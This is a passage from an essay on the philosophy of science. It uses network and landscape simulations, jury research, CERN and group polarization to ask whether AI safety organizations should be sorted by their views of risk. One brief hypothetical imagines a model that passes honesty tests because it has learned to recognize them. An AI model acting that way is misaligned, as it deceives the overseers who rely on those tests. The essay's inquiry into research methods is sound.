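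A model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports the last suggestion. Eight researchers usually choose the method that has paid best so far, but now and then they try the other one. When they did this 5% of the time, the ring performed better. When they did it 35% of the time, the complete network did. (Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrink as the problem gets easier.)

This bears on claim B, that differences of belief are a good way to keep effort spread out. In Zollman's original model, people work only on methods they believe in, so they stop testing a method once nobody believes in it. The model assumes this link between belief and pursuit, so it can't be evidence for it. If some people will work on a method they doubt, the community can share everything and still find out that it was wrong about the method.

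### One advocate for each approach

A set of theorems gives better support for claim B. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks prove that a way of choosing theories can work for a lone researcher but fail for a group, and that the reverse can also happen.

Suppose a psychologist picks a theory at random in round n with probability 1/n, and otherwise uses the theory that has done best so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the psychologist keeps coming back to every theory and eventually settles on the best. But suppose people explore less when they can see more colleagues' results, so that the probability drops to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so each member of the group makes only one or two random choices on average, however long the research goes on. The group can then get stuck on a poor theory that any member working alone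 would have abandoned.

Sharing results can also help a community find the right answer. Suppose each theory has one advocate, who returns to it with probability 1/n in round n and otherwise uses whichever theory has done best so far. An advocate of a mediocre theory who worked alone might never try anything else. But if the advocates share their results, they are certain to find the best theory in the long run, because its advocate keeps returning to it and the others notice when it does well.

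That is a good argument for having people who favor different theories, but it does little to support claim C, that they should work in separate organizations. The guarantee needs only one advocate per theory, and it requires that each person's results can reach everyone else, at least through intermediaries. It also holds only in the limit of endless research, and doesn't establish how many rounds a community needs.

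### Later tests

Recent work mostly suggests that the original finding is one possibility among several. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared the effect of the number of links with the effects of community size, the strength of starting beliefs, the way people learn, and weak ties between groups. They found that cutting links was only one way to keep a community from converging too early, and that gains in accuracy often took a lot of resources. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, writes that variety has little value on easy problems and that, on hard ones, whether it is worth the delay depends on the problem.

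Changing the network or the kind of communication can also change the result. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran the model on a network of contacts that changed over time, as real ones do, and the community reached the right consensus less often than on most of the artificial networks it was compared with. AnneMarie Borg, Daniel Frey, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer replaced the slot machines with arguments that researchers can attack. In their model, as Zollman reports, the value of communication depended on how people shared information and whether they would pass on arguments against their own position. The same group found that variety was correlated with success only under certain conditions, so variety may not always be the cause of a community's efficiency.

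Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated the dispute between the phlogiston and oxygen theories with 16 chemists who each keep both theories in mind. Eight observe how much gas a burning substance takes up, which hardly distinguishes the theories, and eight observe the change in its mass, which favors oxygen. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicts, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the mass observers favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favored oxygen.

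In this model, people keep receiving evidence whatever they believe, so the model doesn't test the Zollman effect. But it resembles two organizations that study different things, perhaps more closely than a ring of gamblers does. Those organizations could read each other's technical results for years and still disagree if neither explained why the results had made it more confident in one theory.

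### Is alignment research a bandit problem?

Some alignment questions are easy to test. Researchers can run thousands of trials to see whether a training method makes today's models more honest, and a method worth having should make a visible difference. Hiding such results from other groups would slow everyone down without any benefit.

The problem looks much harder if the question is which approach would keep a superintelligent system under control. Perhaps only a few people work on each approach, and nobody can run the decisive experiment because no such system exists. By the standards of Rosenstock and colleagues, this is a small community with very little data, where an early disappointing result could easily lead researchers to abandon a good idea.

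But the results probably don't resemble repeated draws from a slot machine. A slot machine pays at a fixed rate, and each play is a fair sample of that rate. An experiment on a current AI model samples how well an approach works on that model, which may not carry over to a much stronger system. If it doesn't, the error is like the one caused by Palmer's stain. A group that kept running the same tests for another ten years would collect more of the same misleading evidence, even if it were shielded from other groups' results. It would need a different kind of test. Varying the tests may then be more valuable than varying the approaches researchers favor, but none of the bandit models includes different kinds of tests.

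Progress in alignment also tends to change the next attempt. People find a proof or a new technique once and then build on it, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues admit that their model, which assumes constant probabilities, doesn't capture such discoveries. Alignment also has no established treatment with a known success rate for doubters to go back to.

Abandoning an approach is probably also less final in AI safety than in the model. Zollman's researchers get stuck because nobody learns more about a method once everyone has stopped using it. In AI, new systems keep appearing, and people who never worked on a neglected approach may notice that a new system has made it more promising. That would make the community less likely to stay stuck, provided someone remembers the approach and is free to work on it.

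The ring's extra reliability is worth having only if the community has time to wait for it. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years can't wait for close to a hundred times as many rounds, while those who expect decades of research have more reason to accept the delay.

Even where the Zollman effect applies, it depends on who sees whose results, and employers matter only if they affect that. Two organizations with opposite views of the risk form a complete network if they publish everything, while a single company forms a sparse one if its teams keep their findings from each other. To get the advantage of a ring network, a segregated field would have to withhold results as well as hire by belief. If each organization were full of firm believers, the field would then combine limited sharing with strong prior beliefs, the conditions under which Zollman's communities failed to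 agree.

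## What do simulations of researchers searching for good approaches show?

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two methods, and neither method changes while they test it. But in much research there are many possible approaches, most of them small variations on others, and people often reach a good one by improving a mediocre one. Philosophers model this kind of search with an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point is an approach and its height is the approach's value. Simulated researchers move around the map looking for high ground.

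### Two hills on a flat map

Each point on Weisberg and Muldoon's map represents a research approach, which consists of a question, instruments, a way of analyzing data and background theories. The point's height is the significance of what a researcher would discover with that approach. A researcher who moves to a neighboring point changes approach slightly. The distance between two points measures only how much the approaches differ, so researchers at neighboring points may work in different countries and never have met.

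The map has 10,201 squares. Most are flat and worthless, and the rest form two smooth hills. No simulated researcher can see the whole map, and the simulations compared three rules for moving around it.

- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep walking in one direction unless the ground falls, in which case they step back and set off in a new random direction.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Otherwise they try an unvisited square.
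- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited, and turn back when the ground falls.

Mavericks seemed far better than the others. Ten mavericks found the tops of both hills in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs.

Weisberg and Muldoon also measured how much of the two hills a community visited. Four hundred followers covered 17%, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. They thought the mavericks were leading stuck followers to better ground. Since being a maverick probably takes a lot of resources, they concluded that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks. But their simulation didn't include those resources, and Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, pointed out that without them the results favored a community of only mavericks.

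### Two programming errors

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found that two of the three rules did not work as described. On flat ground, controls stood still 98% of the time instead of walking on. A follower far from anyone else would step onto a new square, then step back because the visited square it had just left was equally high. It repeated this for the rest of the run. The cause was a "greater than or equal to" sign that should have been "greater than".

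The table gives the results for ten researchers before and after the corrections.

| Rule | Found both peaks, original | Average rounds, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

After the corrections, people who ignored everyone else did best. (Mavericks did worse than in the original even though Alexander and colleagues reported no error in their rule, so other details of the programming may matter too.)

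The benefit of mixing the two groups also disappeared. When Alexander and colleagues counted each group's discoveries separately, 100 followers covered 23% of the valuable ground alone and 21% alongside 50 mavericks. The mavericks made discoveries of their own but didn't help the followers make more. In the original simulation, they had helped by getting followers out of a loop that existed only because of the error.

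Alexander and colleagues also found a rule that beat the mavericks when everyone followed it. Under this rule, researchers walk straight ahead and swerve away from anyone who gets too close. Two hundred of them covered 98% of the valuable ground in 200 rounds, compared with 51% for mavericks. The comparison is a little unfair, because these researchers occasionally have insights that point them toward the nearest peak, and because mavericks stop when they reach one. Still, it shows that people can spread out over different approaches while all using the same rule to choose them.

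### How far researchers can see

Thoma thought the followers were unrealistic because they spent much of their time repeating other people's work, which gains them nothing in the model. The economist John Hicks, for example, followed John Maynard Keynes's lead without rewriting Keynes's *General Theory*. In Thoma's own model, nobody repeats work if they can avoid it. Explorers go to the unvisited square farthest from other people's work, and extractors go to the unvisited square closest to the best thing someone else has found. Thoma also varied how many squares away a researcher could see and jump.

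When researchers could see and jump only one square, mixing did not help. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the map's total value, while an even mix of explorers and extractors had found 8%. At ranges of three squares or more, mixed communities did best, apparently because extractors could see where explorers had succeeded and move there. At a range of ten, mixing also made success more consistent. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation of the share found was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 points when 40% of the community were explorers. When researchers could see and jump anywhere, mixing still helped, but progress was slower because extractors crowded onto the higher hill and neglected the other.

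A mix of strategies therefore helps only if extractors hear about the explorers' work and can take it up. Separate organizations could interfere with both by keeping results private or hiring people who know only one way of working. But separation doesn't have to prevent either, since two organizations can work on very similar approaches and read everything the other publishes.

Explorers also found less per person than extractors, who found more than four times as much at a range of ten. Thoma suggested that prestige and grants for novel work might offset this disadvantage. A strong belief in an unpopular approach might also offset it, which gives some support to claim B.

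Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, objected to judging a community by whether it finds the peaks, because a community with everyone on the highest peak would look successful even though nobody was working on anything else. In Pöyhönen's model, researchers use up the value of a square as they work on it. They also differ in how large an improvement they require before joining a colleague. Mixing researchers with different habits helped only when the problem was hard enough.

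Even that benefit may not come from mixing loners with conformists. A group with a few loners and many conformists is, on average, moderately independent. In *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy adapted Pöyhönen's model to compare such groups with groups of the same average independence whose members were all alike. The two did about equally well, and mixed groups could do better only when their members tolerated some decline in their results before changing course. So a field of moderately independent people might do as well as one divided between loners and conformists, unless researchers are patient with approaches that are going badly.

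In studies of real groups, diversity sometimes improves what a group learns, but often has no effect or a harmful one, according to *The Diversity Gap*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*.

### Rugged ground

Two smooth hills are easy to climb, because anyone who keeps going uphill reaches a peak. On harder problems, a researcher may get stuck on a low peak, where every small change makes the approach worse even though a much better one exists elsewhere. The usual model of such problems is the NK landscape, which biologists developed to study how genes work together. N is the number of choices that make up an approach, and K is how many other choices affect the value of each one.

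If N = 3, a laboratory makes three choices, each either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible approaches, from 000 to 111. If K = 1, the value of each choice depends on that choice and one other, here the next one, with the first choice following the third. Suppose a choice scores 0.6 if it and the next are both 0, 0.9 if both are 1, 0.3 if it is 1 and the next is 0, and 0.2 if it is 0 and the next is 1. An approach's score is the average over its three choices.

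| Approach | Score |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.60 |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 0.37 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 0.47 |
| 111 | 0.90 |

A researcher changes one choice at a time and keeps the change if the score goes up. A researcher at 000 is stuck, because any single change lowers the score to 0.37. One at 110 has a lower score but is one change away from the best approach. If K were 0, a researcher could improve each choice separately and would never get stuck. The larger K is, the more low peaks there are, and the less a researcher can infer from a good approach about its neighbors.

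Learning from others can backfire when similar approaches have unrelated scores. Alexander and colleagues simulated researchers who copied any single change that had worked for a colleague. Copying greatly sped up progress when similar approaches had similar scores, but it made essentially no difference to how well researchers did when the scores were unrelated. In the small example, a researcher at 110 improves by switching the third choice to 1, but a colleague at 000 who copies the switch moves to 001, and their score falls from 0.60 to 0.37. Whether copying helps depends on how closely the scores of similar approaches are related, which researchers don't know in advance.

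### Fast and slow networks

David Lazer and Allan Friedman's 2007 paper *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* simulated people who copied whole approaches. Each person copied their highest-scoring contact if that contact was doing better than they were, and otherwise tried one random change. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the end, much like the densely connected communities in Zollman's very different model.

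To see why, suppose that in the small example A starts at 000 and B at 110. If B sees A's score immediately, B copies 000 and both stay at 0.60 permanently. If B instead works alone for three rounds, B has a one-in-three chance in each round of trying the change that leads to 111, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A can then copy B.

People behaved differently in an experiment that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). They ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil and saw their contacts' results. The map had one high peak among many low ones, which should have favored slow networks, but the fast networks did better.

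Several things may explain the difference. Mason and Watts's players could drill anywhere on the map, so a low peak couldn't trap them as it traps someone who can change only one choice at a time. They played for 15 rounds, and in Lazer and Friedman's simulations slow networks take a while to get ahead. Every player in every network had three contacts, so the experiment never compared seeing a few players' results with seeing everyone's. Players also decided for themselves when to copy and when to explore, and Mason and Watts attributed their result largely to those decisions.

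How people copy each other may matter most. In simulations that Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic published in 2016, slow networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, and fast networks did better when people copied the most common approach among their contacts. AI safety researchers can't easily tell which of their contacts is most successful, because nobody knows how well an approach would work on a superintelligent system. If they tend to adopt whatever is popular instead, Lazer and Friedman's result may not apply to them.

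### Copying a better approach instead of the best

A community can also get some of the benefit of a slow network without giving up communication. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) keeps Lazer and Friedman's setup but adds communities in which people copy a random contact from among those doing better than they are. In the small example, a researcher at 100 with contacts at 000 and 110 would get stuck by copying the best contact, 000, but if they choose at random between the two, they have an even chance of copying 110, from which they can reach 111.

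Wu simulated communities of 100 people on a landscape with over a million possible approaches. The "best" communities were ahead early on, but the "better" communities finished higher in about three quarters of all settings, including every setting where people had at least one round to work alone between rounds of copying. Adding links hurt the "best" communities considerably but hardly affected the "better" ones.

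Everyone in these communities agrees about how good each approach is and follows the same rule, so their variety doesn't require differences of belief or separate organizations. It does require people to pass up the best approach they know of, which may be hard to sustain. When Wu mixed people who followed the two rules, everyone ended up at the same approach, but those who copied the best had higher scores along the way.

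### Researchers who value different things

In most of these models, everyone who looks at an approach gives it the same score. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) drops that assumption. Its simulated scientists search an NK landscape together, but each scores approaches by partly different standards. This is probably the closest any of these simulations comes to modeling different views of the risk, because someone who expects alignment to be very hard will value the same research differently from someone who expects it to be easy.

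When all scientists had the same standards, Michelini and Osorio reproduced Lazer and Friedman's result that scientists in a ring improve more slowly at first than those in a complete network but end up with better approaches. When standards differed, the ring did poorly. Scientists did best when everyone was in contact and also reported the approaches they had tried and rejected. In one example, a scientist tries 111, dislikes it and settles on 010. A colleague with different standards would value 111 highly, but never hears of it if the first scientist reports only 010.

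With this much sharing, even moderately diverse communities eventually did better than uniform ones, measured by how satisfied each scientist was by their own standards. When Michelini and Osorio instead treated one scientist's standards as correct and scored everyone by them, diverse communities never beat uniform ones, and did worse the more diverse they were.

Which measure suits AI safety depends on what people disagree about. Someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction may both have reasonable aims, and different approaches can satisfy each of them. But if two people disagree about whether an approach would keep a superintelligent system under control, at most one of them is right, and anyone satisfied with the wrong approach hasn't succeeded. In that case, scoring everyone by one standard seems more appropriate. Even then, the results don't quite rule out a benefit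 from diversity, because Michelini and Osorio averaged over all the scientists, while the field might need only one group to find something that works. The other groups would still have to recognize it, though, and they might not if they judge it by the wrong standards. Under either measure, diverse communities did better with full sharing than with little, which weakens the case for keeping organizations with different views apart.

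### From searchers to organizations

The researchers in these simulations differ in how they search or in what they value, and none of the simulations includes beliefs about the risk from AI. A person's view of the risk might affect where they start, how far they are willing to move or how they score what they find, and each of these effects would need its own model.

Most of the simulations also don't model organizations. Weisberg and Muldoon allowed that each searcher could represent a research group rather than a person, but such a group has no members who could disagree. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023), a dissertation, does include groups that can withhold results from each other. A group learned best when it withheld its findings while others shared theirs, and worst when others withheld from it. Wu describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group is tempted to withhold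 although both would do better if both shared. These incentives might therefore lead to more secrecy than is good for the field.

Extending the small NK example gives a rough idea of what organizations might add. Suppose two people start at 000 and two at 110, and each of two organizations employs two of them. Colleagues follow Lazer and Friedman's rule, but the organizations don't compare results until after three rounds.

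| Arrangement | Chance that someone has found 111 |
|---|---|
| Sorted by approach, colleagues copy each other freely | 91% |
| Mixed, colleagues copy each other freely | 0% |
| Mixed, everyone works alone for the three rounds | 91% |

Sorting didn't help Zollman's medical researchers in the earlier example, who responded only to evidence. It helps here because colleagues abandon a promising approach as soon as they see a better score. But giving people in mixed organizations time to work alone does exactly as well. Sorting by approach is also different from sorting by risk view. If the optimists and the pessimists all started at 000, neither organization would ever find 111.

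A serious model of segregated organizations would have to give each person a view of the risk and an approach, with a rule for how one affects the other. Organizations would need limited budgets and a way for their members to decide together what to work on, and colleagues would have to influence each other's opinions as well as copy each other's methods. The model could then compare the same people in segregated and mixed organizations, while separately varying how much the organizations tell each other. Otherwise, the model couldn't show whether a benefit came from grouping people by belief or only from limiting what the organizations share.

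A simulation of alignment research would also have to let researchers misjudge how good an approach is. Nearly everyone in these simulations learns an approach's value by trying it once. Alexander and colleagues suggested that if researchers made errors, avoiding other people's approaches could become a bad strategy, because one researcher might wrongly report a good approach as worthless and mavericks would then stay away from it. In alignment, where nobody can yet test an approach on the systems it is meant for, such mistakes could be common and last for years.

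## Why might like-minded organizations protect variety better than mixed ones?

In most of the models so far, researchers change their approach one at a time. An organization can move many people at once, and Kitcher saw that this could save an approach nobody would take up alone. He makes the point in one paragraph of a well-known paper, and it gets little attention, but it is probably the paper's best support for claim C, that people who differ should work in separate organizations.

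### Moving together

For approaches that need a critical mass of people, Kitcher used this S-shaped return function:

p(3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³)

As before, n is the number of people on the approach and p is its ceiling. The approach can use m people, and any more add nothing. Kitcher writes m as kN, where N is the size of the community and k is now the fraction of it that the approach can use.

In this version of the molecule example, each method can use 20 people. All 100 chemists are doing crystallography, which has a 0.5 chance of success, while guesswork has at best a 0.2 chance. With the same prize as before, each crystallographer has a 0.005 chance of winning. The table gives the prospects of people who switch to guesswork together.

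| People who switch together | Chance that guesswork succeeds | Each switcher's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0052 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

Someone who switches alone loses more than two thirds of their chance of the prize, so nobody does. Four people who switch together do slightly better than before, and twenty who switch together double their chances. Kitcher's condition was that a laboratory should have more than kN members, here 20, because it can then bring the method to its full potential without outside help. In this example, a much smaller group is enough to start the shift, because its move gives others a reason to follow. People keep switching until about 28 are using guesswork.

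If 20 of the 100 crystallographers switch to the other method, the remaining 80 are still four times as many as their method can use, so its chance of success stays at 0.5. The community's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7, assuming the two methods can't both work.

The prize does less to encourage variety in a smaller field. If 40 chemists all use crystallography, each has a 0.0125 chance of winning, and those who switched to guesswork would each have a lower chance, however many switched. The community would still do best with 20 people on each method. Some chemists would therefore have to switch for another reason, and believing in guesswork is an obvious one.

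The laboratories in Kitcher's example depend on the director's authority rather than on shared belief. The director decides to switch and the graduate students go along, an arrangement the paper calls "local autocracy". AI safety researchers are probably harder to order around than graduate students, at least if they can easily find another job. A director whose staff already believe in an approach doesn't need to order anyone. This seems to be the closest link between the laboratory result and claim C, but it matters only where directors have little authority. Kitcher also allowed a director to move part of a laboratory, so a large mixed organization could put a team of 20 on guesswork and keep everyone else on their current work.

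### Letting a minority decide

A mixed organization might never put that team together, because most of its members would rather do something else. The legal scholar Heather Gerken raised a similar problem about juries in a 2005 article, "Second-Order Diversity". *Second-Order Diversity Revisited* (Abramson, 2014) explains the argument with Gerken's example of a state that is 35% Black and 65% white. If every jury of twelve mirrored the population, each would have about four Black members and a white majority. With random selection, juries would differ more from one another, and about 8% would have a Black majority.

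Gerken called variety within each jury first-order diversity and variation between juries second-order diversity. A minority with a few seats on every jury has some influence everywhere but never decides a case, whereas if juries vary, it decides some of them. Gerken's companion article, *Dissenting by Deciding*, makes the same point about school committees and local governments, where an overall minority can be a majority in one place and act on its views instead of just objecting.

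Gerken was concerned with fairness, but the same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a field has 200 researchers in ten organizations of 20, and each organization works on whatever most of its members favor. Suppose also that 30% of the field, or 60 people, favor one approach.

| How the 200 researchers are divided | Organizations that pursue the minority's approach |
|---|---|
| Every organization mirrors the field, with 6 supporters and 14 others | 0 of 10 |
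| At random | Usually 0 of 10 |
| Sorted by view | 3 of 10 |
| Supporters arranged in majorities of 11 to 9 | 5 of 10 |

With random hiring, supporters have only about a 12% chance of being a majority in at least one organization. If the same 200 people were instead split at random into 40 organizations of five, supporters would have a majority in about six. A field of many small organizations may therefore get a fair amount of variety without anyone trying to produce it.

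The last row of the table is a problem for the case for uniform organizations. Gerken's argument favors variation between organizations, but doesn't require the members of each one to agree. Eleven supporters can outvote nine doubters, so five organizations with that split would all pursue the approach, while sorting people by view would give only three that did. These majorities are fragile, because an organization would lose its majority if one supporter changed sides. The argument for complete uniformity therefore still depends on how much colleagues change each other's minds.

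Sorting also distributes effort by popularity, which needn't match the best split. An approach with ten supporters couldn't fill even one organization of 20.

Research organizations don't usually vote on what to study, and a mixed one could give the approach's six supporters a budget. Whether this works as well as sorting depends on critical mass. If the approach can use 20 people, Kitcher's S-shaped function gives a team of six only about 22% of a full team's chance of success. There would be ten such teams, whereas sorting would put the same 60 people into three full teams. If the ten small teams fail for unrelated reasons, at least one will succeed in about 91% of the cases where a full team would. If they all fail for the same reason, such as not having enough computing power, having ten small teams is no better than having one.

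Abramson rejects Gerken's conclusion about juries. Gerken thinks that jurors in a minority rarely persuade anyone and mostly give in to social pressure, while Abramson cites a growing body of research in which mixed juries deliberate better and avoid some of the biases of uniform ones. Like-minded research organizations would presumably lose some internal criticism too. The most familiar objection to having juries that differ from one another is that courts ought to treat similar cases alike, and it looks unfair if the verdict depends on who happened to be on the jury. This objection hardly applies to research. Two research organizations that reach different verdicts on the same approach aren't being unfair to anyone, and claim A, that the field should spread its effort over rival approaches, gives a reason to want such disagreement.

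### A few links between groups

Separate organizations can still talk to each other, and some research on partly isolated groups bears on how much they should. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, simulated an organization of several hundred people in groups of seven. Each person is right, wrong or undecided on each of 100 questions. The questions come in blocks of five, and a block scores 5 points if all five answers are right and 0 otherwise, so the top score is 100. On each question, people may adopt the majority answer among their higher-scoring contacts.

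At first, nearly all of a person's six contacts are in their own group. The simulation then replaces some of these links with links to random people elsewhere in the organization. Over 100 runs, scores were highest when about 10% of the links were random, and tended to fall as the share rose above that. More outside links helped good answers spread faster, but everyone's beliefs became alike before the groups had worked out many different combinations. The average score was only 36.7 when everyone was in contact with everyone, and close to zero when the groups had no outside links.

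That last result follows largely from the model's design, because the simulated people can only copy each other and never run experiments. Each person starts with a 1 in 243 chance of having any given block right, so more than half of the groups start without a single correct block among their seven members. Everyone in such a group scores zero, so nobody has a better contact to copy, and the group never changes. Real organizations also learn from their own research, so isolation would presumably harm them less.

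The comparison between 10% and 100% random links is more informative, since people have six contacts on average in both cases and only the grouping differs. In Zollman's model, clustering made a community less likely to find the better method. Clustering helped here, perhaps because different groups can solve parts of these problems separately and then combine them, whereas Zollman's researchers had to choose between two methods. The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), reports that a moderate number of links remained best across a wide range of conditions, including different levels of problem complexity and turnover.

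An experiment with people had a similar result. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients, along two separate paths. Each step along a path produced a better remedy than the last, but to get further, students eventually had to combine the third new ingredient from one path with the third from the other.

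The students played 72 rounds in groups of six. In 12 of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each round. Each of the other 12 groups was divided into three pairs, and for the first 36 rounds players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three rounds and then returned to their own.

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both of the ingredients they needed and went on to combine them, but none of the fully connected groups found both. Although the fully connected groups did better early on, on average they had found their best remedy after only 35 rounds. Players copied success quickly, adopting a useful new ingredient within two rounds of its discovery in almost 70% of cases. Once a whole group was some way along one path, starting again on the other meant accepting lower scores for a while, which discouraged players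 from trying it.

In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine. If every pair had chosen its path by tossing a coin, we would expect this in three of the 12 groups. In the other two failed groups, the pairs started on different paths, but after a visit the pairs with lower scores abandoned theirs.

Neither Fang and colleagues nor Derex and Boyd tested like-mindedness. They assigned people, or their beliefs, at random, and the groups came to differ because they were apart. Both studies therefore support separation with some contact. In three groups, all the pairs took the same path, which is a reason to make sure organizations start out differently, but a funder could do that by assigning approaches. The two groups that converged after a visit suggest more of a role for belief, because a pair convinced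 of its own path might have stayed on it after seeing a higher score elsewhere.

All the groups in the experiment had some contact, so the results don't show how complete isolation would have done. Copying was also unusually easy, because a player could learn to make someone else's ingredient by clicking on it. Derex and Boyd expect that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups would lose knowledge and innovate less, which would make some intermediate level of contact best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) also concludes that intermediate levels of fragmentation are best for accumulating innovations.

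Alignment research would resemble this task if the eventual solution combined methods that different groups had developed separately, such as one for reading an AI model's internal states and one for training it. If one approach is enough on its own, the experiment is less relevant. Keeping approaches apart may still be useful in that case, but explaining why would require a different theoretical model.

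### Two detectors at CERN

Particle physicists separate researchers on purpose. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, two collaborations of several thousand people each, ATLAS and CMS, look for much the same things in proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Their detectors are on opposite sides of the collider's 27-kilometer ring.

The two collaborations use separate detectors, with different magnet systems and different materials for measuring the energy of particles. They also keep their data separate and generally don't show each other a result until it is ready. On July 4, 2012, each announced that it had found a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. A fault in one detector or a mistake by one team of analysts could hardly have caused the other collaboration to find a particle of about the same mass.

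They also share much, including the accelerator, the theory they are testing and some of the basic software. In 2015 they combined their measurements to get a more precise mass for the Higgs boson than either had alone. As in the experiment with the students, much of the valuable contact came after each side had worked separately for a while. The arrangement isn't foolproof. In December 2015 both collaborations reported hints of another new particle, which disappeared when they collected more data the following year.

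Most physicists join ATLAS or CMS because their university or institute belongs to it, not because of what they believe. Each collaboration includes people with different opinions about what lies beyond known physics. Although both organizations are mixed in this way, they have mostly taken the same approach.

Their separation protects physics mainly against shared mistakes, like the one caused by the stain in Palmer's ulcer study. It does much less to keep people working on an unpopular approach. An AI safety equivalent might be two organizations that test the same model for deception, using methods they developed independently, and compare results only at the end. That could be very useful whatever either organization thought about the probability of catastrophe.

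### How a boundary can protect a better method

Members of ATLAS and CMS broadly agree on what counts as a good measurement. Boundaries may matter more when researchers disagree about methods. In *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities*, Smaldino and O'Connor (2020) modeled scientists who review each other's papers and adopt the methods that get published. If reviewers prefer work that uses their own methods, or can't judge other methods competently, a poor method can last indefinitely in a field where everyone already uses it.

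A simpler version of the idea shows how a boundary can protect a good method. Suppose a good method produces a sound result 60% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. Reviewers accept every sound result that used their own method, but only half of the sound results that used the other one. If 10% of a field uses the good method, its users publish 33% of their studies and everyone else publishes 38%. The good method becomes less common unless more than 20% of the field already uses it. In a separate field where everyone uses it, researchers publish 60% of their studies.

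On these numbers, a small camp with a better method should stay separate from the larger field until it has grown. This is an argument for claim C, and perhaps the one that best fits organizations divided by outlook, because people with different views of the risk may well discount each other's results. Smaldino and O'Connor also want to keep scientific disciplines distinct, because people tend to conform and a single merged community could lose useful methods.

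The same boundary will protect a bad method just as well. Sports scientists adopted a statistical technique called magnitude-based inference after two members of their field introduced it in 2006. The two distributed it in spreadsheets that people could use without understanding the mathematics. Its high rate of false positives made it easier to publish results from small samples. According to Smaldino and O'Connor, statisticians universally considered it misleading, but sports scientists published hundreds of papers with it, including a much-cited one on the benefits of foam rolling after exercise. Reviewers who used the technique themselves readily approved it.

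The technique began to lose support when statisticians reviewed papers for sports science journals, rejected its inventors' defense of it, and worked with the sports scientists who wanted reform. One leading journal banned it. Smaldino and O'Connor found in a second model that this kind of contact between fields can help a better method spread, either because outsiders give credit for good work or because people copy successful researchers in other fields.

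The simple example behaves the same way. In a field where everyone uses the poor method, the good one starts to spread once reviewers from a field that uses it handle more than a fifth of the papers. For the poor method to spread in the other field, its users would have to review more than four fifths of the papers there. Limited contact therefore helps the better method, while a complete merger could eliminate it if its users were too few.

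This depends on reviewers being able to recognize a sound result, even if they discount it. That may not hold for alignment, where someone who expects the problem to be very hard could regard an optimist's successful test as no evidence. If reviewers can't tell which method works better, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 50%, and contact just favors whichever camp has more reviewers. A boundary would then be most useful for preserving a minority's approach, but outside reviewers could do little to correct that approach if it was wrong.

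## What goes wrong when like-minded organizations stay apart?

Sports scientists who relied on magnitude-based inference saw no reason to question it when they reviewed each other's papers. The philosopher Helen Longino has a general explanation for failures like this. Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. People who all make the same assumption seldom notice it, and someone with a different outlook is more likely to.

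Longino doubts that anyone can guarantee to keep social values out of science, and thinks it better to ask which values play a role and whose they are. On this view, a result becomes objective by surviving criticism from several standpoints. That requires a community with places to voice criticism, members who sometimes change their minds because of it, shared standards, and enough equality that nobody's rank settles an argument.

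An organization whose members share a view of the risk can hold seminars and internal reviews every week and still lack anyone who would raise the important objection. Suppose its staff train a model not to deceive people, and the model passes 99% of their honesty tests. Optimists may take this as good news. A pessimist would ask whether the model had learned to recognize the tests, but if the organization has no pessimists, no one may ever ask.

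### Talking to people who agree

Like-minded groups also tend to become more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) gives the example that people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Groups from liberal Boulder moved to the left, groups from conservative Colorado Springs moved to the right, and members of the same group disagreed less afterward.

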